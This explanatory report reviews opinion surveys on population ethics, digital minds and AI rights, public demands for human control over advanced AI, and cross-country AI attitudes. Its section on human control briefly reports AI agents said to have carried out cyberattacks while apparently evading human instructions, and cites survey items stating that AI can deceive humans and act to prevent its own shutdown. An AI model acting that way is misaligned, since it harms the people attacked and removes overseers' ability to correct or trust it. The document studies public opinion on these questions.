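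Caviola and colleagues say that people care more about the number of unhappy people than the number of happy ones, and increasingly so in larger populations. The table supports the first claim, since misery moves the answer further from the neutral column than happiness does at every population size. But the effect of misery falls from 1.61 points in the top row to 1.16 in the bottom row, so the concern about misery doesn't seem to grow. All three columns fall because people like very large populations less, whatever life in them is like. Several participants mentioned crowding despite having accepted that there would be none. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from this research that the public's views favour giving priority to preventing futures with vast numbers of miserable beings. That conclusion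 goes well beyond a preference about imaginary civilisations, since people might rank preventing such futures below present problems, as they do preventing extinction.

Average happiness strongly influenced people's choices when it conflicted with total happiness. In an experiment with 461 people, participants tended to prefer 1,000 people at happiness level 100 to a billion people at level 50, although the billion have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. Some may have misread the scale. The researchers had removed 159 people who didn't know what level 0 meant. Of these, 96 thought it meant extreme unhappiness, which would make level 50 roughly neutral. The remaining participants may still have felt that 50 out of 100 was mediocre.

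Caviola and colleagues had told half of these people to follow their first gut reaction and the other half to "think long and hard". Reflection moved the answers about half a point towards the larger total in the happy versions, but not enough for people to choose the billion. The researchers also warned the reflection group not to follow their gut reaction blindly, which could have pushed them away from whatever they thought of first. The experiment therefore can't show that careful thought by itself favours the total.

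The most surprising answers concerned suffering. In another experiment, 245 people compared two civilisations. One had 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable, at −100 on the scale. The other had the same 1,000 and another 1,000 who were suffering less, at −10, −50 or −90. Participants tended to prefer the larger civilisation, even when the extra people were at −90, presumably because its average was less bad. Reflection made no detectable difference. Yet when asked in general terms, the same participants said that adding unhappy people to an even unhappier population was bad. This inconsistency suggests that many had no settled view.

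### After reading the case for a large future

While MacAskill was planning his book, a researcher surveyed 403 college-educated Americans to see how people would react to its arguments. All respondents read two persuasive passages before answering. The first argued that future generations matter as much as the present one, that society neglects them, and that people can help them, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. The second argued that future lives could be wonderful, that there should therefore be as many as possible without making existing people worse off, and that humanity must eventually spread through the galaxy.

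| Statement or choice | Average, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| We should do more to help future generations | 6.0 |
| People in the distant future matter just as much as those alive today | 5.8 |
| I agree with the first passage | 5.5 |
| I hope humanity will spread to other solar systems | 4.7 |
| I agree with the second passage | 4.3 |
| I would pay five percentage points more tax to help only future generations | 4.3 |
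| I prefer a civilisation of 10 billion to one of 1 billion | 3.6 |

The high figures are weak evidence of what Americans normally think, because respondents had just read only one side of the argument and few people will tell a researcher that some human beings matter less than others. Every respondent read the passages before answering, so the survey can't show whether the passages persuaded anyone. Support for helping future generations was much weaker when it meant paying more tax. In online polls of self-selected respondents that the economist Robin Hanson describes in *Who Cares About The Future?*, the median respondent put only 3.3% of the weight in their choices on anything that would happen after their death.

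The survey is more informative where people resisted the argument. They had just read that a larger population was better, but they still leaned towards the smaller one. Caviola and colleagues gave almost the same choice to people who had not read such a passage, and their average response was 3.7. The samples differ, but there is no sign that the passage made people want a larger population.

Some respondents didn't accept the terms of the question, which ruled out overpopulation and shortages. Of the 74 who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, 25 said it would have more resources and 22 that it would be less crowded. Rejecting the terms can't explain everyone's answer, since 125 of the 403 respondents had no preference. Among the 34 who strongly preferred the larger civilisation, the most common reason was that it would contain more happy people.

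In the second passage, the wish for more happy lives was the reason for settling other solar systems, but respondents liked the settlements better than the larger population. Part of the difference may come from the format, because people tend to agree with hopeful statements, while the population question made them choose. Their written reasons suggest that they also saw the two as separate issues. Of the 75 who strongly favoured settlement, only one wanted it so that more people could exist. Thirty-five were excited by discovery or by humanity's potential, and 28 thought settlement necessary for survival. Fourteen wanted more room or resources, so a dislike of crowding could lead people to favour both a smaller population and more planets.

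## Digital minds and their place in society

In the distant future, some computers could have happy or miserable lives. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. A program that writes a moving letter isn't a digital mind unless it also has experiences. Researchers have surveyed people on whether such minds could exist, whether anyone should create them, whether their welfare would matter and whether they should have rights.

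The longest series of answers comes from the AIMS survey, in which the Sentience Institute asks Americans about "sentient" robots and AIs, meaning those that can have good and bad experiences.

- Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, report on 1,232 adults surveyed in late 2021.
- Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, report on 1,169 adults surveyed in April and May 2023.
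- *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) combines those two waves with a supplementary survey of another 1,099 adults in 2023.
- Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report on 1,099 adults surveyed in late 2024.

These samples come from commercial opt-in panels, though the researchers call them nationally representative. The percentages agreeing with each statement also exclude respondents who chose "No opinion", so the share of all respondents who agreed was lower.

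### Could digital minds exist?

In the 2024 wave, 35% of respondents said sentient AI was possible, 25% said it wasn't and 40% were not sure. On a separate question, 17% said sentient AI already existed, though some of them may have been opt-in respondents who answer yes regardless of the question.

People sound more confident when asked for a date. The median forecast put sentient AI ten years away in 2021 and five years away in 2023, though the change was not statistically significant. Pauketat and colleagues excluded people who said "never" and entered a zero for those who thought sentient AI already existed, which lowers the medians.

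*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) put the same questions to 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. The survey, conducted in May 2024, asked for probabilities so that people could express doubt. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. It used a stricter definition, which included only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

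| Chance that digital minds will exist | US public | AI researchers | 67 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already, in 2024 or 2025 | 5% | 1% | 4.5% |
| By 2034 (specialists: by 2040) | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Never | 25% | 10% | 27% |

The figures are medians, except for the specialists' 27%, which is 100% minus their 73% estimate that someone will eventually create digital minds. All three groups also estimated that the chance would reach 50% in 2050. This agreement between groups is less impressive because people within the first two groups disagreed widely. Their estimates for 2100 had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points in each group, so many answers must have been far from the median.

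Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important, because they recruited partly from digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations. The specialists put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola said even he found the 90% and 73% figures a little surprising. The bias doesn't show in the table, where AI researchers gave a higher figure for 2100 than the specialists did, but the specialists' stricter standard may have lowered their figure enough to hide it.

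People are much more sceptical about particular machines. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola (2025) ran five experiments in which a total of 3,455 participants imagined meeting future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, participants rated even the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant and far less so than a chimpanzee. Ratings rose when the scenario said that experts accepted the system's consciousness. They rose most when the AI had gradually changed from a human while keeping the person's memories, which resembles slow mind uploading.

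These ratings may be consistent with the public's 60% for 2100. Anyone who thinks ants feel something and rates a machine the same as an ant has attributed subjective experience to it under Dreksler and colleagues' definition. The average also hides a split between the many participants who rated the advanced systems very low and the many who rated them very high. And a person can expect somebody to build a conscious machine this century but doubt that the one in the story is conscious, since human-like behaviour could be an imitation.

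### Should anyone create them?

In the 2021 AIMS survey, 57.7% of respondents agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Agreement was 61.5% in the main 2023 wave, 69.5% in that year's supplement and 66% in 2024.

The rise between the first two waves narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many questions. The eight-point rise from 2021 to 2024 is about twice what chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. But the two 2023 surveys also differ by eight points, and opinion is unlikely to have moved that far within the year. The supplement asked about human extinction and several other bans, which may have made people more willing to support this one. Support for a ban has probably grown, but it is unclear by how much.

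Dreksler and colleagues found far less support for a ban: 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Part of the difference comes from the answer options, which included a neutral midpoint and "I don't know". The remaining 28% presumably chose one of these. Excluding them raises support to 43%, which closes about a third of the gap with AIMS in 2024.

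People's views may also depend on who has to act. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31% disagreed. Some people apparently want companies to hold back without wanting the government to force them. These percentages are the exact reverse of those for the statement about government action, which could be a coincidence or an error in the paper. Each person saw only seven of the fourteen statements about developers, governments, risks and benefits, so roughly 400 members of the public rated each one.

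AI researchers were much more opposed to restrictions than the public. Only 17% agreed that developers should never build such systems, and 66% disagreed with a government ban. They were evenly split on regulating immediately, which 66% of the public supported. However, 68% of the researchers and 85% of the public wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now. Respondents weren't told whether the safeguards should protect people or the AI systems, so these figures may combine two concerns.

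Caviola and Saad asked their specialists about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would allow time to prepare. Opponents worried that digital minds might then arrive later, when more was at stake.

### Would their welfare matter?

In the 2021 AIMS wave, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 48% agreed that they deserve a place in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. In the 2023 supplement, 68% agreed that we must not cause unnecessary suffering to language models if they develop the capacity to suffer, while 43% supported welfare standards for robots and AIs. Agreeing to avoid needless cruelty commits people to very little, whereas a welfare standard might restrict what they can do with a machine they own.

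Someone can want both to protect sentient AI and to ban it, because the ban is about whether to create such machines and the statement on respect is about how to treat any that exist. By the 2021 figures, at least a third of respondents held both views, assuming that roughly the same people had an opinion on both statements.

Some people may even support the ban out of concern for sentient AIs, because they expect companies to make them work in misery and think it kinder not to create them. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) reports that respondents in the first two AIMS waves had mixed expectations about how humans would treat sentient AI. The questions covered exploiting its labour, treating it cruelly and using it in research.

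If people supported a ban on sentient AI mainly to protect the AIs, those who cared more about sentient AI would support it more strongly. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues measured support for caution using the ban and two related statements, and found that it was correlated with seeing AI as a threat but not with moral consideration for sentient AI. Supporters may include both people who fear sentient AIs and people who worry about the AIs' welfare, and the two groups could cancel each other out in the correlation. Pollsters could test this by asking supporters whether they would still want a ban if sentient AIs were certain to be harmless, and whether they would if the AIs were certain to be happy.

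The correlation matters because campaigners might assume that one cause helps or harms the other. After the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues suggested that growing fear of AI could reduce moral consideration for it. People did see AI as significantly more threatening than in 2021, but support for protecting sentient AI fell only slightly, which could be due to chance. Concern for companion robots that resemble animals increased significantly. Only nine of the 93 comparisons between the two waves showed a significant change.

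Even people who give sentient AI some consideration rank it low. In AIMS, respondents gave more consideration to both animals and the environment. Dreksler and colleagues likewise found much more support for protecting animals and the environment than for protecting AI systems with subjective experience. Support for protecting these systems was closer to support for protecting businesses. The public and the AI researchers were each divided on whether to protect such systems for their own sake.

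Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that a system had experiences before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67% for the public and 65% for researchers. This standard is demanding, because the public's median estimate of the chance that any such system will exist by 2100 is only 60%, and the chance that a particular system has experiences must usually be lower. Some philosophers argue that a realistic possibility of suffering is enough to justify precautions, but the typical respondent's standard would allow people to mistreat a machine that had an even chance of feeling pain.

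The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives overall, but leaned slightly towards yes. They answered assuming that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning AI system and would arrive by 2040. Optimists expected that designers would build digital minds to feel well, or that the minds would be able to change themselves. Pessimists pointed to suffering during training, mistreatment by users, and designers who ignore welfare. The median specialist thought that within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together might have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

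### Should they have rights?

Support for legal rights for sentient AI barely changed between the first two AIMS waves, rising from 37.2% in 2021 to 37.7% in 2023. Far more people think sentient AIs deserve respect than think they deserve rights.

Dreksler and colleagues told people to assume they were confident that an AI system had experiences, then asked about specific rights and duties for it. Strong majorities of both groups thought it should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. More people agreed than disagreed with protecting it by law, and with caring for it like a pet. Freedom of expression, citizenship and voting had some of the lowest support.

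People therefore want digital minds to have most of an adult's duties but few of an adult's freedoms. Duties such as honesty and fairness protect humans, so even someone who cares nothing for the machine has reason to support them, whereas voting rights would give the machine power over people. This fits the 2021 AIMS wave, in which most Americans said that AIs should be subservient to humans. The public and researchers disagreed mainly about access to energy, maintenance and self-development, which 49% of the public and 35% of researchers supported. The public may have thought of these as looking after a machine, while researchers may have thought about the risks of entitling a system to improve itself.

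The specialists expected similar limits to last. They thought that within ten years of the first digital mind, a substantial share of the public would believe such minds exist, but that groups would disagree deeply. They also thought people would greatly underestimate how much the minds could enjoy or suffer. They expected moderate support for basic protection from harm and little for full civil rights, and they disagreed on whether this would become a major political issue.

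Most of the specialists also expected many digital minds to claim to have experiences or to demand protection for themselves. No survey can ask those minds today. Their testimony would also need checking, because the specialists expected a minority of digital minds to falsely deny having experiences and a minority of other AI systems to falsely claim them.

### Does using chatbots change these views?

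*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) suggests that public scepticism may weaken as AI systems become better at human-like interaction. Ladak and Caviola's experiments give this some support, since participants rated a system as more conscious when a story had them imagine forming an emotional connection with it. Months of real conversation could have a different effect. A user might grow attached to a chatbot, or notice its mistakes and conclude that it isn't conscious.

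The AIMS data are mixed on whether people with more exposure to AI show more moral concern for it. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Of these, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. The Prolific group showed less moral concern for AI, and fewer of them believed that sentient AI already existed (11% against 17%) or supported a ban (57%). But after controlling for sample, the researchers found that people who had read or watched more about AI showed more moral concern for it.

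The Prolific group was also more liberal and less religious, and the measured differences between the samples explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern, so experience with chatbots is unlikely to be the main cause. In the 2021 wave, owning a robot or AI device did not predict moral consideration, but exposure to stories and news about AI predicted five of the six measures of it. As with science fiction and mind uploading, this doesn't show that the stories changed anyone's views.

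Even people who turn to AI for support disagree about whether it should have legal rights. In September 2025, the polling firm Verasight surveyed 353 Americans who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports that 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, and another 8% thought they should eventually have rights similar to humans. About a third (34%) thought no AI should have legal rights, and 20% were unsure. The results cover only people who had used AI this way, so they can't show whether using it made them more sympathetic to AI rights. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning people who don't use chatbots to talk to one every day for several months, and asking them the AIMS questions before and after.

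## Human control over advanced AI

In September 2026, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

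Respondents can agree without giving anything up, as they can with the statement that AI requires careful management. The question also doesn't specify which humans should be in control. One person might be content if the company that built an AI could switch it off, while another might want a government ban.

### Before and after the incidents

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia after news that several leading AI companies had disclosed cyberattacks by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to the poll, the agents seemed to be evading human instructions. But most survey answers from autumn 2026 are close to earlier ones.

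| Opinion | Earlier | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 60% (AIMS, 2023) | 65% |
| AI is bad for society, or does more harm than good | 54% (Quinnipiac, April 2025) | 58% |
| The government should do more to regulate AI | 69% (Quinnipiac, April 2025) | nearly 70% (Georgia only) |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 60% (Navigator, December 2025) | 66% |
| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (Navigator, December 2025) | 21% |

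The first two rows leave out people who took no position, because the 2023 AIMS survey let respondents choose "uncertain" and the AP-NORC poll apparently didn't, since its three answers add up to 99%. Without that adjustment, concern about the pace of AI would seem to have risen from 49% in the AIMS survey to 64% in the AP-NORC poll.

The 58% comes from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports on an October poll, and the Quinnipiac figures are cited by the Future of Life Institute. These pollsters used different wording and samples, so small changes in the first three rows mean little. The last two rows are more reliable because they come from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that tracked the same measures over time (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

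The share who wanted AI near the top of the political agenda rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in early October. The incidents probably contributed, but other events may have too. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* notes that the leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Americans seem to have cared more about AI as an issue that autumn without changing their minds much about what to do.

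### Slower, and faster than China

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. Most respondents wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

These wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough that the US could slow down and stay ahead. Otherwise people would have to choose between them, which the survey apparently didn't ask them to do. When AP-NORC asked people to rate several priorities for the government, slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, far below the share for human control. This suggests that most people would give up competing with China before human control, but they rated each goal separately, which is easier than choosing one to sacrifice.

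Slowing AI development is also less popular than some other remedies when people have to choose from a list. In the Public Record survey of late 2025, Anthropic asked people to choose up to three things that should happen to ensure that AI serves humanity's interests. The top choices were holding companies legally liable for harm (47%), putting safety before growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%). Many people who think AI is moving too fast may therefore care less about its speed than about who is liable when it causes harm.

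### Do 95% of Americans reject a race?

The Future of Life Institute released the best-known poll on superintelligence in October 2025, alongside its call for a prohibition. The institute wants the prohibition to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe. Because public support is one of the conditions, a poll showing little support strengthens the case for the prohibition. The polling firm used similar language, sorting people by whether they were "bought in" to continued development under current conditions.

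Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results, which show how people divided on "superhuman AI", described in the survey as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share |
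|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | about 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| None of these | about 4% |

Tegmark's 95% is everyone outside the fifth row, including people with no clear position and the 11% who would let companies proceed as they do with other products. Many of these people might be happy with competition between companies, which is what the institute means by a race. The figures support the weaker claim that nearly two thirds of respondents would hold superhuman AI back for now or forever.

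The institute also says that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but another question in the same survey suggests a higher figure. Bryson Gillette asked people whether they supported or opposed several approaches, including unrestricted development. Among the 15% of respondents who knew least about AI, 39% supported it. Those supporters alone make up nearly 6% of the whole sample.

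When asked about the same set of approaches, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. These groups overlap, since at least 37% must have supported both. Someone could consistently want a pause first and regulated development later, but some people may have approved of anything that sounded cautious.

The institute adds that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. On superhuman AI, 72% of those with high knowledge scores did not support it, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But people earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who believes those things has good reason to want safeguards, so the score partly measures alarm about AI. The pattern changed when people rated their own knowledge, with 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert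 knowledge supporting unrestricted development.

### Never and not yet

The institute's press release describes 64% of respondents as wanting superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on its safety, but that figure includes the 30% who said it should never be developed. Proof of safety would satisfy the other 34%, who chose "not yet". The 30% passed over that option even though it already required such proof, so they either object to something other than danger or don't believe anyone could prove such a machine safe.

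Opposition was weaker for "expert-level AI", described as performing as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Only 17% wanted to rule it out forever, and 40% wanted to halt it until it was proven safe. People therefore seem to draw a line somewhere above human ability, although the descriptions may have contributed to the difference. Respondents read that superhuman AI's planning can "outmaneuver human organizations" and that many researchers expected it to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

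A survey from the same month shows how much the share who say "never" can depend on the question. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. Although the survey had introduced AI with everyday examples such as self-driving cars and film recommendations, 26.5% agreed and 49.5% disagreed.

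The share of people who firmly oppose any AI is probably closer to 13% than to 26.5%. Although 26.5% agreed with Eom and colleagues' statement, half of them agreed only "somewhat", and they had no option to accept AI under conditions. Some would probably have chosen "not yet" if they could. In the same survey, 61% supported research involving AI. Taken literally, the 26.5% would also mean that more people reject all AI than reject expert-level AI, which makes little sense. The 13% who agreed or strongly agreed is more consistent with CBS News' finding that very few people want to stop AI completely.

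### What people want control for

People could want human control because they fear for their safety, want to keep their jobs, dislike depending on machines, or think the public should have a say. Pollsters seldom ask people to choose between these reasons, and when pollsters list several, people tend to agree with all of them.

When Bryson Gillette asked people to rate six reasons against superhuman AI, similar shares thought each was a good one: 66% for human extinction, 65% for the concentration of power, and 61% for the least popular reason, changes to human society and values. The Future of Life Institute names replacement and extinction as the top reasons against advanced AI, but the differences are so small that the ranking could easily be due to chance. Most people also accepted reasons in favour, such as solving major scientific problems (67%) and ending scarcity (66%).

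Safety and security was the most common choice in Navigator Research's poll, where 44% of people picked it as one of their top two concerns. That option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the 44% includes people worried about scams as well as people who fear extinction. ABC News reports separate figures, with 73% seeing a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% seeing a high risk of human extinction.

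Many of these fears are about how other people might use AI. CBS News found more worry about people using AI models to harm others than about models acting on their own. Anthropic's respondents likewise mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". An AI that always obeyed its user would not ease these fears, because they are about what users might do with it.

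Still, many people take the loss of control seriously. The Russian polling firm Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online in November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that over 60% called them justified, though the two answers it lists, "definitely" (18%) and "rather" (41%), total 59%. Another 31% called the fears exaggerated.

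In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *Terminator*. Keeping AI under human control would not by itself address his concern about work, because a perfectly controlled truck could still replace him.

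ABC News found that 62% of respondents saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This dependence could develop through ordinary use of an otherwise safe product. Eom and colleagues found that 64% expected AI to make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. People with these concerns may want to limit how far AI enters their lives, even if engineers prove it is safe.

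*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, November 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans and concludes that they don't find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. This may help explain some of the "never" answers, because a safety test doesn't address the objection of people who would dislike the future even if everything went to plan.

Whether people want a say in decisions about AI is harder to measure. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 74% of respondents were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, but people can object to a few companies making the decisions without wanting to make them themselves. Eom and colleagues asked how much of the public debate on AI policy should be devoted to the science and how much to the public's values. On average, respondents gave 57% to the science and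 42% to values.

### Whom people trust to decide

Some people would accept advanced AI only if certain people or groups controlled it. In two surveys, independent experts were the most trusted, and AI companies ranked last or near last.

| Decision-maker | Trusted to decide how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, late 2025) | Among the three most trusted to regulate AI (Navigator Research, October 2026) |
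|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% | 48% |
| Federal government | 20% | not asked |
| A new federal agency for AI | not asked | 33% |
| International bodies | 20% | 21% |
| AI companies | 15% | 21% |
| None of those listed | not given | 17% |

The 15% is more believable because an AI company published it against its own interest. Bryson Gillette's results are slightly more favourable to the industry. Technology companies came fourth among those who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, though the companies came first among people who knew least about AI.

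Distrust of companies doesn't imply trust in government. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions, so at least half wanted government involvement without trusting the federal government to decide. On handling AI, the AP-NORC poll found that 23% trusted the Democratic Party more, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither, while 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance.

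Yet majorities of both parties think the federal government is doing too little to regulate AI, according to an ABC News poll reported in iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. People may prefer a government they distrust to no outside check at all. Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse in Georgia, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that companies left to themselves "regulate toward their own interest". She would accept either the government or a third party as the regulator.

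The Georgia question offered a choice between government regulation and self-regulation by companies, with no option for both. Julie Durham, a Republican who uses ChatGPT every day, said "it's got to be dual". CBS News found that Americans generally want companies and the government to share responsibility, so the Georgia result shows little support for self-regulation but not how many people want the government to act alone.

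Public support for independent experts is also difficult to turn into a policy, because the term leaves open who would appoint them, whether they could overrule a company, and which experts would count. People can imagine experts who share their own concerns, just as they can imagine a new agency with no record of failure. Support might fall if pollsters named the people on the panel. They could measure any drop by asking half the sample about "independent experts" and the other half about a specific committee, with its members and powers described.

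### Tegmark's twelve futures

These polls mostly cover the next few years. In his 2017 questionnaire for the book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark asked people to choose among twelve societies set in the more distant future. Six of them show the main ways of dividing control between humans and AI.

| Tegmark's name | Who is in control |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Humans, through a surveillance state that bans research towards superintelligence |
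| Reversion | Humans, after returning to a society without advanced technology |
| Enslaved god | The humans who confine a superintelligence and use what it produces |
| Gatekeeper | Mostly humans, with a superintelligence that only prevents anyone from building another |
| Protector god | A hidden superintelligence that leaves people feeling in charge of their lives |
| Benevolent dictator | A superintelligence that openly runs society by strict rules, which most people welcome |

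The other six range from utopias that humans share with machines or technologically enhanced people to futures where AI replaces humanity or humans destroy themselves.

The futures on this list differ in ways that the phrase "human control" doesn't capture. In the enslaved god future, humans control the AI, but most people might have no say over those humans. The 1984 future would satisfy anyone who says "never", but a government would watch everyone. A benevolent dictator might meet every demand for safety and still offend people who think humans should govern themselves.

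However, the percentages who preferred each society are weak evidence of what the public prefers, because the respondents were self-selected. For example, if 30% of the public preferred the gatekeeper, and those people were three times as likely as everyone else to respond, the gatekeeper would get 56% of the answers. Collecting a million more responses in the same way would not change that. Nobody can correct the figure without knowing how people's views affected their chance of responding.

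The answers also predate today's AI systems, and Tegmark's readers may have changed their minds since. The New Indian Express' *Mankind's fate at the hinge of history* describes his own move from "mindful optimism" in the book to calling the competition between AI companies a "suicide race".

The names are another problem, since few people would vote for something called "1984" or feel comfortable about an "enslaved god". A pollster could remove the names, describe each society in the same number of words and put the choice to a random sample. Comparing the 1984 and gatekeeper futures would be particularly useful, because both prevent a new superintelligence, 1984 through human surveillance and gatekeeper through a superintelligent machine. People who preferred the gatekeeper would be accepting that machine to avoid a surveillance state.

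## How far countries, religions, experts and the public disagree

When surveys find a gap between two groups, it is usually a gap between their averages, and people within each group differ from one another far more than the averages do. News stories often report such a gap as if the groups held opposite views, for example that Americans fear AI and Koreans don't, or that believers reject enhancement and atheists welcome it.

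One way to measure how far groups disagree is to calculate what share of the variation in people's answers lies between groups rather than within them. The share would be 100% if all Koreans gave one answer and all Americans gave another, and zero if both countries had the same mix of answers.

### A significant gap with wide overlap

In the first of their two surveys on ideal lives, Hornsey and colleagues found that people in holistic cultures, such as China and India, asked for less health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem than people elsewhere. They give the size of the difference as a partial eta squared of .04. This means that the type of culture accounts for about 4% of the variation that remains after allowing for age, sex, income, education and political views. (The test result printed beside it works out at 3.5%.)

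They also put the gap between the two averages at 0.38 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers are spread. For two groups of equal size, a gap of *d* standard deviations accounts for this share of the variation:

*d*² / (*d*² + 4)

With *d* at 0.38, the share is again about 3.5%.

If the answers in each group followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, a randomly chosen person from elsewhere would ask for more than a randomly chosen person from a holistic culture about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the two averages were equal. About 35% of people in holistic cultures would ask for more than the average person elsewhere. These figures are approximate because so many people chose exactly 100 for health that the real answers don't follow a bell curve.

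The gap is still highly statistically significant. This means only that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large, and in a large sample that can be true of even a very small gap. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations would pass the usual test while accounting for 0.2% of the variation.

Within countries, women asked for more than men by 0.28 standard deviations in the first survey, about three quarters of the gap between cultures. In the second survey, the difference between women and men shrank to 0.10 while the cultural gap stayed at 0.39, so the cultural gap is the more dependable of the two. The cultural gap was wider among people with lower incomes in both surveys.

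For a yes-or-no question, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares answering yes in two groups of equal size, and let *p* be their average. The share of variation between the groups is then

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² / (4*p*(1 − *p*))

A division between groups can have political effects even when it accounts for only a small share of the variation in people's views. If 60% of one country and 40% of another favour a technology, the formula gives a share of 4%. Knowing someone's country would hardly help you guess their view, but the two countries would vote in opposite directions.

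### Concern about AI in 25 countries

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* draws on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries in early 2025 and on two American surveys that spring. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives the full results.

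| Country | Heard a lot about AI | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Equally both | Trust own country to regulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 10% | 38% | 44% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 10% | 37% | 36% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 10% | 39% | 22% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 17% | 43% | 54% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 17% | 53% | 70% |
| Israel | 36% | 21% | 29% | 34% | 72% |
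| India | 14% | 19% | 16% | 39% | 89% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 22% | 61% | 55% |

The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. With all 25 countries weighted equally, differences between countries account for about 4% of the variation in this answer. Answers can differ more by age than by country. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. That 31-point gap is wider than the 20-point gap between the most excited country, Israel (29%), and the least excited, Canada (9%).

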